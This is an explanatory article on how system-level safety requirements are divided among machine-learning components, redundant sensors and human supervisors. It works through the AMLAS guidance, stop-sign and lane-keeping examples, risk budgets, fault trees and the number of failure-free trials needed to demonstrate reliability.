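# Allocating system safety requirements to machine-learning components: how redundancy and human oversight change what the component must guarantee

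## What it means to allocate a safety requirement

To allocate a safety requirement, engineers take what a whole system must do to stay acceptably safe and divide it among the system's components and the people who work with them. They did this for aircraft and nuclear plants long before machine learning (ML), in which a computer program acquires its behaviour from training examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. ML makes allocation harder because engineers cannot yet inspect a trained model and work out in advance when it will go wrong. But an ML component, meaning a trained model together with the hardware and software that run it, rarely works alone. A car with a learned pedestrian detector may also have a radar that can trigger the brakes and a driver who can press them. A model that reads X-ray images may pass its findings to a clinician. If the radar or the clinician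 catches some of the model's mistakes, the model can perhaps be less reliable than it would have to be by itself, but working out how much less is difficult.

For example, a vehicle on a building site might be required to stop for a person in its path, failing at most once in 100,000 encounters. An ML component finds people in the vehicle's camera images, and a conventional sensor or a human supervisor may detect some of the people it misses.

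### Hazards, failures and requirements

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. The site vehicle creates a hazard whenever it keeps moving towards someone in its path. They define risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. The severity of a collision with a heavy vehicle varies little, so designers have to lower the risk by reducing the frequency, which is why so many safety requirements contain a number.

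A system fails when it departs from its specified or expected behaviour, and the cause of a failure is a fault. Engineers apply both terms at each level of a system. If the detector on the site vehicle overlooks a person, the detector has failed. For the vehicle, that is only a fault, and the vehicle fails if nothing else stops it. Allocation depends on this difference between a component's failure and the system's.

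A system safety requirement fixes what the whole system must do, or must not do, to keep the risk of a hazard acceptable. The limit of one missed stop in 100,000 encounters is such a requirement, and it doesn't refer to cameras or neural networks. It limits the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a function fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. This measure suits equipment that is rarely needed, such as the shutdown system of a nuclear plant, which acts only when the plant leaves its safe range. For equipment that works all the time, engineers usually count failures per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby put the tolerable rate of catastrophic failures in a commercial aircraft at about one in a billion hours.

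### Why a model has no safety of its own

Whether a model is safe depends on what it is used for and where. A network that finds people in pictures does no harm if it misses someone while sorting holiday photographs, but the same error on the site vehicle can kill. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues observed in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) that a humanoid robot assisting the residents of a retirement home may be physically the same as one working in a factory, but the hazards and the ways of controlling them differ between the two places.

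*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), makes the same point with examples about the model. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than misreading it as 70, although a plain accuracy score counts the two errors equally. According to the guidance, developers of an ML-based cancer screening system should record how closely an independent clinician scrutinises its output, because that changes what the model has to achieve. Another example is models that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. They are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which shift with demand and capacity.

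An accident can happen even when the sensors would score well on a test of whether they detected something. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path in Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle, and the laser scanner then labelled her "other", "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown" in changing order. The software that combined these readings gave priority to one sensor and then another, so the object tracker never established a path for her.

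Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component failures from system failures, in which parts that all meet their requirements interact in a way nobody foresaw. They classify the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX as system failures or a mix of the two types. This limits what allocation can achieve, because a system whose components all meet their shares of a requirement can still do harm if the people who divided the requirement misunderstood how the shares fit together. For current ML, however, Bloomfield and Rushby judge component failure to be a significant problem in its own right, and they concentrate on it.

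In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) turn the principle into a rule that safety claims for an ML component can be made only in relation to a given system, a role within it, an environment and a set of hazards. They complain that developers often ask whether the technology is safe when they should ask about the system that contains it. The same rule appears in NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) and in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which extends the York method to models that learn by trial and reward. Both documents build on the York work, so they are not independent support for it. Bloomfield and Rushby, from a different tradition of safety engineering, also call safety a system property, and none of these writers seriously disputes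 the point.

### The York guidance and its two notes

The first version of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) appeared in February 2021, and the same six authors published the journal version in 2025. The method's six stages run alongside the development of an ML component and cover, in order, scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. It produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For the site vehicle's detector, a safety case might support the claim "it misses few enough people" with test results, records of how the developers chose their training images, and trials with the finished vehicle. Paterson and colleagues report applications of AMLAS to a program that recommends doses for sepsis patients, automatic emergency braking for pedestrians,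 and a wildfire alert system.

Allocation is the first activity. The safety engineer derives the ML component's requirements from the system safety requirements and from descriptions of the system, its operating environment and the component itself. These requirements are written without ML terms. In one example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. Translating such requirements into measurable properties of a model is a later step, with its own difficulties.

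One of the two short notes accompanying the activity covers redundancy, which here means that something else in the system can do the same safety job. Hawkins and colleagues write that redundancy from other, non-machine-learnt components "may reduce the assurance burden on the ML component", and that the allocated requirements should reflect this. The assurance burden is the evidence and argument a developer needs to justify the claim that a component meets its requirement. Under this wording, adding a radar with conventional software can reduce the burden, but adding a second neural network does not, presumably because two learned models may fail on the same difficult scenes.

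The note on people is more guarded. A human may provide oversight, by checking and correcting what the component does, or fallback, by taking over when it fails. Hawkins and colleagues want the allocation to reflect these contributions and any human-factors problems that come with them. The problem they name is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or miss what the automation did not flag, instead of checking for oneself. They do not say that human involvement lightens the burden on the component. Attentive supervision of the site vehicle might justify a lighter burden, but a supervisor who no longer watches because the vehicle always stops would justify little or no reduction.

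Neither note gives a method for deciding how large a reduction to allow, or describes the evidence a developer would need to justify it. This is partly because Hawkins and colleagues reserve the word "shall" for required elements and offer notes only as clarification. They do require the allocation to take account of the system architecture and the operating environment, so an engineer must consider the radar and the supervisor, but they do not specify how much weight to give either.

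The second reason is in the safety argument. The template for the ML component's safety case includes an explicit assumption that the system safety process has identified the right requirements for the component. The support for this assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system, which AMLAS does not cover. This division of labour is sensible, since the team that trains a detector cannot vouch for a supervisor's attention. But a developer who follows AMLAS and shows that the detector meets its requirement still depends on someone else to show that the requirement was strict enough. The journal version omits the two notes and discusses redundancy at the deployment stage, among the obligations on the wider system.

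Later guidance gives a clearer warning about human oversight but does less to show how to measure its effect. The NHS supplement calls for "full consideration" of automation bias and similar human factors, but again doesn't explain how to turn that into a requirement. *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report v2* (2026), from a British regulatory trial scheme for AI medical devices, observes that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control, since users may scrutinise a device less once they are used to its being right. If so, a model's accuracy can reduce the value of the human check.

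One way around the problem is to allocate the requirement as if no other part of the system could help. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does roughly this for an emergency braking system with a single channel (one complete path from sensing to output). The loss or malfunction of any element compromises the whole path, so the ML component receives a stricter target than it would in a design with redundant or diverse parts. The paper presents the result as a tolerable worst case and a conservative starting point. This approach is defensible if the component can meet the target. If it cannot, or if nobody can gather enough evidence to show that it does, the designer has to consider which other parts of the system could take on some of the requirement.

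### Trusting the component, or trusting what surrounds it

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two perspectives on this choice. Engineers who take the trustworthiness perspective try to justify confidence in the ML component itself through careful training, testing, analysis and built-in restrictions. Those who take the dependability perspective, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, aim to trust the component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that engineers know how to assure. The most important of these parts is the guard, which checks the ML component while it runs and intervenes when the component breaks a safety condition.

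Their case for the second attitude starts from the level of confidence that dangerous systems require. Testing alone cannot provide it because it would take an impossibly large number of tests, so conventional assurance also relies on a thorough understanding of how a design works internally. They consider that understanding infeasible at present for ML. The remedy is to treat the ML component as suspect and protect the system from it, as engineers have long done when using bought-in software, or software of uncertain origin, in critical systems.

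A guard can work well for an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. ML may fly the aircraft, but a conventional navigation system can detect when it strays, and a conventional guidance system can then take control. This leaves hardly any requirement on the ML component for the hazard of leaving the airspace. A self-driving car is a much harder case because its guard must locate pedestrians, which on a city street usually requires ML as well. If the guard relies on the main system's perception, it will also miss any pedestrian the main system misses. Sometimes the designer can avoid this problem by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a shuttle bus that doesn't need sophisticated perception because it runs on its own isolated track.

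Because of cases like the self-driving car, they treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum and accept that many systems need both. An engineer's position on the spectrum depends on how much "credit" the engineer gives the ML component in the argument for the system's safety, from none at the pure dependability end to full credit at the trustworthiness end. They criticize work near the trustworthiness end for often failing to assess realistically how bad the possible harms are and how confident developers must be that those harms will be prevented. This criticism concerns practice, and a careful developer could answer it. The claim that nobody can yet understand an ML component well enough is more serious, and it bears directly on methods such as AMLAS, whose whole purpose is to build a safety case for the component.

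The note on redundancy lets a developer who uses AMLAS move some way towards the dependability end. Something else must then guarantee whatever the ML component no longer has to. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who cannot remove every source of ignition and so may install a fire suppression system, but must then also deal with the hazard that the system fails. Similarly, a developer who adds a sensor to back up the site vehicle's detector must deal with the hazard that the sensor fails, which matters most when the detector has already missed someone.

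## From a system hazard to a requirement on the component

The site vehicle may miss at most one stop in 100,000 encounters, but a developer cannot train a detector to meet that limit, because the detector only turns camera images into labelled boxes. Other software tracks the people in those boxes and decides when to brake, and the brakes stop the vehicle. Someone has to work out how good the boxes must be for the vehicle to meet its limit.

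Engineers derive a component requirement from a system hazard in a fixed order. They name the hazard, list the ways the component could contribute to it, decide how much risk is acceptable, and give the component a share of that risk. They then write a requirement on the component's output, and choose ML metrics such as precision or recall last. A developer who starts with a target of 95% accuracy cannot tell whether it is needlessly strict or far too lax.

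### Ways of being wrong

To find a component's possible contributions, safety engineers run through a standard list of ways in which an output can be wrong. For the site vehicle's detector, the list might look like this:

| Failure condition | What the detector does | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Reports nobody although a person is in the path | The vehicle drives on |
| Commission | Reports a person where there is only a traffic cone | The vehicle brakes hard and a truck runs into it from behind |
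| Early | Reports a clear path while the person is still leaving it | The vehicle sets off too soon |
| Late | Reports the person when the vehicle is too close to stop | The vehicle brakes but still hits the person |
| Wrong value | Places the person two metres to one side | The vehicle treats the person as out of its way |

The limit of one missed stop in 100,000 has to cover every row except commission. If the engineers allocate all of it to omissions, they leave no allowance for late or misplaced detections. Needless braking requires a separate limit, and meeting one limit makes the other harder to meet, because a detector that reports people more readily misses fewer of them but raises more false alarms.

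Errors of the same type can also differ greatly in their effects. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures a missed object by the hardest braking the vehicle would then need to avoid a collision, and a persistent false object by the speed the vehicle loses unnecessarily. Such measures help an engineer separate the misses that matter from those the vehicle could handle with light braking.

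### The stop-sign example

Paterson and colleagues derive the requirement for a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. The hazard is that the car enters a junction without stopping. They suggest using a careful and competent human driver as the benchmark for how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The engineer then divides this number by the number of stop signs the car meets in 1,000 miles to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign.

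They don't give either number, so a reader cannot check the arithmetic behind their final percentages. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful driver misses one stop sign in 10,000 miles and the car meets 200 stop signs every 1,000 miles. The car would then be allowed to miss one sign in 2,000, or 0.05%.

The next step depends on the rest of the car. As the car approaches a sign, the detector gives a result for each camera frame, so the component that makes driving decisions has many chances to register the sign. How many frames the detector must get right depends on the frame rate and on how the decision component combines the results. The engineer also needs the car's maximum speed and its braking performance on a bad road to calculate how far away the car must recognise the sign to stop comfortably.

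Paterson and colleagues derive three requirements on the detector from these considerations. It must detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. The probability that it reports a sign where there is none must be below 1% in each frame, because a car that stops without reason may be hit from behind or provoke other drivers into overtaking suddenly. Finally, it must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position, because a misplaced sign may seem to apply to the wrong road in a dense road layout.

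All three depend on assumptions about the rest of the car that the requirements themselves leave out.

### What the percentages take for granted

At an assumed 30 frames a second, a 1% chance of a false detection in each frame means one false stop sign about every three seconds. A car that braked for each one would be unusable. The requirement makes sense only if later software ignores brief detections.

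Suppose the decision component acts only after five consecutive frames show a sign. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of five false detections in a row is one in ten billion, and the car makes a false stop about once in 90,000 hours. If another team later shortens the rule to two frames so that the car reacts faster, the same detector causes about eleven false stops an hour while still meeting its requirement. Even the five-frame rule fails if the false detections share a cause. For example, an advertising board with a red octagon on it may cause false detections for as long as it is in view. Paterson and colleagues name advertising boards and trees as likely sources of such errors.

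The 95% figure for real signs raises the same difficulty. At 30 mph the car covers 80 metres in six seconds, which gives the detector about 180 frames. If it misses each frame independently with a probability of 5%, it will almost never miss five in a row, so the misses do no harm. But a detector that finds 19 signs in every frame and misses the twentieth in every frame, perhaps because the paint has faded, also has a miss rate of 5%. The car then drives past one stop sign in twenty, which is a hundred times the invented limit of one in 2,000.

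Real detectors fall between these extremes. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever makes the detector fail in one frame is likely to make it fail in the next. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) similarly describes errors in estimated distance as likely to be positively correlated between adjacent updates.

The words "any stop sign" allow a stricter reading, in which the detector must achieve 95% for each sign. It could then miss only nine of the 180 frames, or about four metres of travel at 30 mph, and the car would nearly always be safe. No detector will reach 95% on every sign, however, so the requirement must also specify the share of signs on which it may fall short. In the invented example that share is 0.05%, and meeting the safety requirement depends mostly on it. Pooling the frames from all the signs and checking that 95%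 are correct does not measure this share.

Pooling also treats all distances alike. A car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 30 metres to stop from 30 mph, even with no delay before braking, so a first detection at 20 metres comes too late for a comfortable stop. From just under 50 mph, the car needs the full 80 metres.

### From detection rates to a score for the model

The last step turns the three component requirements into something an ML developer can train and test against. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a common score for object detectors. A detector attaches a confidence value to each box it draws, and the developer sets a threshold above which a box counts as a detection. A lower threshold increases recall, the share of real signs the detector finds, but usually reduces precision, the share of its detections that are real. Average precision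 summarizes precision at all levels of recall as one number between 0 and 1, and mean average precision averages that number over the types of object the detector looks for. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, which developers measure by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover.

The resulting ML requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Paterson and colleagues choose this score because it combines missed signs, false signs and position errors. However, a detector can reach 0.90 and still break the first component requirement. If it finds the sign in 90% of frames, never raises a false alarm, and finds nothing in the remaining frames at any threshold, its average precision is 0.90, but it misses twice as many frames as that requirement allows.

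The score does not measure distance in metres either. A box may fit a sign almost perfectly in the image while the software misjudges how far away the sign is. To justify the threshold, Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that a box overlap poor enough to violate the score also violates the 1.2 metre limit. As worded, this would show only that the score does not reject detectors that place signs well enough. For safety, the developer has to show the converse, that every detector with an acceptable score places signs within 1.2 metres.

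Paterson and colleagues themselves warn that a single value can rarely define safe performance, and they compare the rates of missed and false detections directly when choosing between candidate models. It would be safer to include those two rates in the ML requirements and keep the combined score as an additional check. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) similarly found that the usual ML metrics do not show whether a perception system's output is good enough for safe driving.

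A second ML requirement is that the score of 0.90 must hold across a range of conditions. These include four levels each of rain, fog and glare, three levels of ambient light, and signs that are up to half hidden or severely damaged. The listed values make 1,728 combinations, though some may not occur in practice. If only a few test images contain heavy fog, the average score over the whole test set can stay above 0.90 even though the detector fails badly in those images. Paterson and colleagues therefore want test images that cover the extremes and difficult combinations, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. This part of the requirement may be the hardest to support. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reviewed earlier work on performance targets for cars and found none that examined whether a target met under one condition is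 also met under another.

### Counting consecutive failures

A requirement can explicitly address runs of bad frames. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does this for a function that keeps a car in the centre of a highway lane. The car travels at 31 metres per second, about 70 mph, and an ML component finds the lane markings in camera images. At system level, the probability of leaving the safe part of the road must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or once in 100 million hours.

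Perception, which includes the ML component and a conventional lane tracker, receives a little under half of that allowance. The probability that its estimate of the car's sideways position is wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames must not exceed 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Another requirement lets the tracker fill in missing markings from earlier frames for at most 0.94 seconds. The corresponding component-level limit is 94 frames, which implies that the camera runs at 100 frames a second. The 143 frames therefore last 1.43 seconds, in which the car covers about 44 metres.

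This is a better form of requirement than a bare percentage per frame. The template that Shahbeigi and colleagues propose for ML components has separate fields for the number of inputs over which the limit applies, the permitted probability of failure, and the confidence with which the requirement must hold. They also recognise that some failures don't behave like chance events. If a certain kind of road surface always makes the model fail, the failure lasts as long as the surface does, and developers have to remove the cause instead of assigning it a probability.

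The step from these requirements to ML metrics is less convincing. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate how often the model may be wrong in a single frame if a run of 143 bad frames is to stay extremely unlikely. They assume that errors become more likely by a factor of 1.05 as a run continues, and conclude that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, an accuracy of 0.973. These figures fit a calculation that multiplies 143 failure probabilities, each 5% larger than the one before. But in that calculation the failure probability for a single frame exceeds 1 after about 75 frames, so the result is hard to interpret as a real bound. Their limit on undetected markings fits a different assumption, that the 94 frames fail independently.

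They then relax the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889, citing "architectural mitigations" and the results of offline validation. This raises the permitted error rate about fourfold, from 2.7% to 11.1%. The change is a safety credit, which means that one component's requirement is relaxed because something else will catch its failures. The tracker may well justify some credit, since it can bridge short gaps, but they do not say how many errors it catches or how they arrived at a factor of four. The requirements for recall (above 0.910) and precision (above 0.995) are still based on the stricter 2.7% limit, so the final set combines figures with and without the credit.

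The last ML requirement also contains a units error. It limits the mean squared error in the position of detected markings to 0.66 metres, the same number as the limit on the car's sideways error, but mean squared error is measured in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception requirement permits. Anyone who only checked that the same number appeared at each level would miss this.

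Other applications of AMLAS divide the task differently. According to Paterson and colleagues, the safety case for a satellite-based wildfire alert system centres on two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. Both depend directly on what the model detects. A warning must also arrive in time, but that depends largely on when a satellite passes over and how quickly its data reach the ground, so training the model better would do little to meet a timeliness requirement. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) covers the ML component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, where a late detection may be as bad as none. Paterson and colleagues report that the SMIRK team stressed the role of context and safety requirements, especially in combination with simulation. Simulation can test the allocation by showing whether a vehicle stops when its detector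 just meets its requirement.

### Dividing a risk budget by calculation

The examples so far rely on engineering judgement to set the component's share. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, try to calculate it. SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) concerns harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a working detector that misses a pedestrian. Under ISO 21448, the relevant car standard, developers set an acceptance criterion for this risk. Yu and colleagues take theirs from the American accident rate, at 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one event in 1.5 million hours.

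One approach is to multiply four probabilities for each kind of perception error: that the error occurs, that it occurs in a situation where it matters, that nobody can then control the situation, and that harm of the relevant severity follows. The sum of these products over all kinds of error must stay within the acceptance criterion. *The missing link* (2021) uses a similar product of exposure, misperception rate and crash rate, but also requires evidence that the list of misperceptions includes every one that could cause a crash. Without that evidence, the sum may look acceptable only because an error is missing from it.

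Yu and colleagues treat errors in an object's position or speed separately, limiting their size instead of their probability. They simulated a car at 130 km/h closing on another at 80 km/h, which then braked hard. They found that the first car's distance estimate could be wrong by up to 17 metres at a distance of about 110 metres, with a matching limit of about 10 km/h on the speed estimate. A crash is still possible within these limits, but the difference in speed at impact stays within 50 km/h, the severity that Yu and colleagues accept. They also report that other combinations of speed allow only smaller position errors, which would make their chosen limit the most lenient.

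For objects that the car misses altogether, they divide the road ahead into eight bands of 25 metres. Using recordings of highway traffic, they simulated what would happen if a following car failed to detect the one in front for a second, and counted the collisions in each band. The permitted rates then have to satisfy

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p₈e₈ ≤ 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

where p is the rate at which perception may miss an object in a band and e is the probability that the situation is one in which the miss leads to a collision. Many sets of rates satisfy this inequality, and Yu and colleagues choose the one that would need the least test driving. Their solution permits 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour within 25 metres, 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ between 25 and 50 metres, and 1.56 × 10⁻³ between 175 and 200 metres. The most distant band has a limit about 300 times as lenient as the nearest. This is a real advance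 on a single detection rate for all distances, and the general pattern is likely to hold even if the exact numbers do not.

The absolute numbers are weaker because the calculation allocates the entire risk budget to missed objects. Yu and colleagues leave out false objects on the grounds that responding to one carries little risk of a collision, although elsewhere they describe a false object in heavy rain as a cause of hazardous braking. They also assume that planning, braking and steering contribute almost no risk, since developers can verify these parts thoroughly in simulation. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), an earlier model linking perception errors to vehicle failures, excludes planning errors on the grounds that a formal set of rules for safe driving can contain them.

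That assumption may not hold. In the simulations in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the failure rate of the driving policy, which decides what the car does, had the dominant effect on safety. Perception usually worked, so most of the danger came from what the car did after it had detected a hazard correctly. This result depends on the failure rates assumed for each part and does not prove that planning dominates in real cars. But an engineer who gives planning no share of the risk needs evidence that its share is near zero, just as they would for any other figure.

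Yu and colleagues divide the tracking system's requirement further, between a camera detector and a laser-scanner (lidar) detector. They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that credits each contributor with its average effect over all possible combinations of contributors. They altered the detectors' outputs, observed how the tracker's miss rate changed, and set limits based on the estimated effects. The camera detector may miss up to 9.67% of objects and the lidar detector up to 3.49%. The solution also permits false-positive rates of 74% and 68%, because the calculation limited only missed objects and included no requirement on commission.

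To check the result, they fed the tracker data with errors at the permitted levels and found that it missed objects at a rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ per frame. They report that this meets the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but at ten frames a second it would mean about five missed frames an hour. They derived the limit from one-second gaps, which matter far more than a single missed frame, so they would have to count those gaps to find out whether the system meets the limit.

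The standard's method of dividing an acceptance criterion has critics too. Yu and colleagues cite an argument by Putze and colleagues that ISO 21448 misuses conditional probabilities and treats some of them as independent of the system under study. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the standard's decomposition as having a clear mathematical mechanism, and the version by Putze and colleagues as more complex, with additional dependencies. For example, the probability that a driver behind can avoid a braking car may depend on how the car brakes. If it does, an engineer cannot simply take that probability from statistics about human drivers.

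### Working backwards through a fault tree

Somebody has to identify the errors that matter before a budget can be calculated. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines the search for errors with the division of the risk. It starts with a hazard and operability study, a technique from the chemical industry in which a team of experts uses a list of guide words to find possible deviations from a design and asks what would happen if each one occurred.

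Their example is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and power cables. For the data that flow from its object detector to its path planner, the guide words include "too late", "wrong value" and "no value". A misclassification may produce a wrong value, and the robot may then navigate erratically, come too close to a cable or hit it. The team also records possible remedies, including acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and a rule that the robot keeps its distance when it is uncertain. Only the minimum reliability is a requirement on the model's performance. The other two would let different parts of the robot help meet the safety requirement.

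The engineers next write out each chain of events from cause to consequence and join the chains into a fault tree, with the accident or loss at the top and the failures of individual components at the bottom. Logic gates between them show whether any one of several failures is enough to cause the event above, or whether all of them must happen together. The engineers can calculate the probability of the top event from the probabilities of the component failures. To allocate requirements, they work in the other direction. They set a limit on the probability of the top event, then try different probabilities for the component failures until the total is within the limit and each component can achieve its share.

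The top event for the site vehicle is failing to stop for a person, with a limit of ten in a million encounters. It happens if perception fails or if the brakes and their control software fail. Because either failure is enough, their probabilities approximately add. If the engineers allocate two in a million to the brakes and control software, perception may fail eight times in a million. A second sensor would add a gate at which both sensors must fail for perception to fail. The detector's limit could then be higher, by an amount that depends on how often the two sensors fail together.

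Dong and colleagues express the requirement on a classifier as the probability that it misclassifies a randomly chosen input, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs in use. They note that only misclassifications relevant to safety should count. Because their definition treats successive inputs as independent, an engineer still has to convert a limit per encounter into a limit per image, which raises the same difficulties as the stop-sign example. The tree also does not supply the limit at its top. For the underwater robot, they suggest the performance of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but warn that there may be too little data on that performance.

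Both methods make the allocation easier to examine. The fault tree makes engineers ask which failures can cause the hazard alone and which do so only in combination, and the budget calculation ties each permitted error rate to a stated level of risk. Neither can correct a wrong estimate of how the rest of the system will respond.

### The assumption beneath the component's safety case

AMLAS leaves such estimates to the safety case for the whole system. The component's own safety case only assumes, in assumption A1.1, that the requirements allocated to the component are right. In the stop-sign example, A1.1 covers the number of signs a human driver misses, the number of signs per mile, the frame rate, the car's top speed, its braking on a wet road and the rule that filters out brief detections. The team that trains the detector controls none of these. AMLAS requires developers to validate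 their ML requirements through expert review or simulation, but against the requirements already allocated to the component. If the allocated requirement is to recognise signs at 80 metres when it should have been 120, ML requirements that match it perfectly will contain the same mistake.

Paterson and colleagues say that developers should combine AMLAS with guidance that covers the wider system, such as ISO 21448. The system's engineers need to record where each figure in the allocation came from and who is responsible for keeping it true. The five-frame filter, for example, needs its own requirement so that nobody can shorten it without revisiting the detector's allocation. Engineers can also test the whole allocation by simulating the vehicle with a detector that only just meets its requirements and makes errors both singly and in runs.

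The assumption can fail because the original analysis overlooked a component or a hazard. Car makers have traditionally skipped detailed safety analysis for components that need only ordinary quality management. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that such components can still contribute to hazards when they contain AI, particularly in perception. These components receive no safety requirements, so no component-level safety case would reveal the omission.

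Developers had applied AMLAS to a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, but Paterson and colleagues report that new hazardous conditions came to light during deployment. In one of them, the model correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue on the map it showed to the clinician. That output would have met a requirement on classification alone. The discovery led the team to re-evaluate the hazard analysis behind the requirements.

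## The assurance burden and what a lighter requirement saves

Once engineers have correctly derived a requirement, they must still show that the component meets it. Suppose the site vehicle's detector has a true miss rate of one person in 50,000. Adding a radar doesn't change that rate, because the detector still receives the same images and makes the same mistakes. But the radar may change how many misses the engineers can tolerate, and so how much evidence they need to claim that the detector is good enough.

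*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) separates setting a reliability goal from achieving it and from gaining confidence that the system has achieved it. Allocation changes the goal and the evidence needed, but not the component's actual reliability. A detector may far exceed its requirement and still be unusable because nobody can demonstrate that it does. A lighter requirement can make a detector acceptable even though it misses as many people as before.

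### How many trials a requirement takes

If a component fails with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent of one another, the chance that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers choose n so large that a component with this failure probability would almost certainly have failed by then. For 95% confidence they need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, so supporting a failure probability of at most p at 95% confidence takes at least (ln 20)/p, or about 3/p, failure-free trials. For 99% confidence, it takes about 4.6/p trials.

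| Permitted failure probability | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | Failure-free trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

The 95% means that a component that fails more often than the limit allows has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. A component that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to be good enough, because that also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test.

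If nothing else could stop the site vehicle, its detector would need 300,000 failure-free encounters, assuming it is allowed the whole limit of one missed stop in 100,000. If the engineers set aside two in a million for the brakes, as in the fault tree, the detector would need 375,000. On a site with 100 encounters a day, one vehicle would take more than eight years to complete even 300,000.

The detector would also have to be much better than its requirement to have a good chance of passing. A detector that fails exactly once in 100,000 encounters passes only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower.

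Showing with 95% confidence that a component's probability of failure per test is below p takes about 3/p tests if none fail, and about 4.7/p if the test plan allows for one failure from the start. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed once failures occur "astronomical", which is too strong for a component that does not change. The main difficulty is that developers usually retrain a detector after a serious miss, so the earlier trials tested a different model. Littlewood and Strigini raise this problem for ordinary software, where a repair may introduce a new fault. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except another long run without failures.

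All these numbers hold only if the trials represent real use. Engineers must select each kind of test case as often as it would occur in operation, and they need a reliable way to tell whether the component handled each case correctly. Dong and colleagues treat reliability as depending on both the software and how people use it, so the same detector can have different failure probabilities on two building sites. The trials must also be independent. A hundred encounters with the same worker in the same jacket on the same sunny afternoon provide much less information than a hundred different encounters. Salako and Muhammad (2025) report in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result.

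### Where testing runs out

The aircraft limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is far too low to verify by testing. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running continuously. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, find that testing one copy of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would take over a million years, on average, to produce a single failure.

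Butler and Finelli also ask whether testers could save time by fixing faults as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The search would take so long because the remaining faults are the ones that cause failures least often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

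Testing takes less time when a function is rarely needed and testers can run each case quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 months of testing at ten inputs a second could show that a system with one input a day meets the same target. This helps the site vehicle somewhat, because its developers can replay recorded encounters faster than they happened. But they still need 300,000 different recordings that represent the site, with a correct record of where the people were in each.

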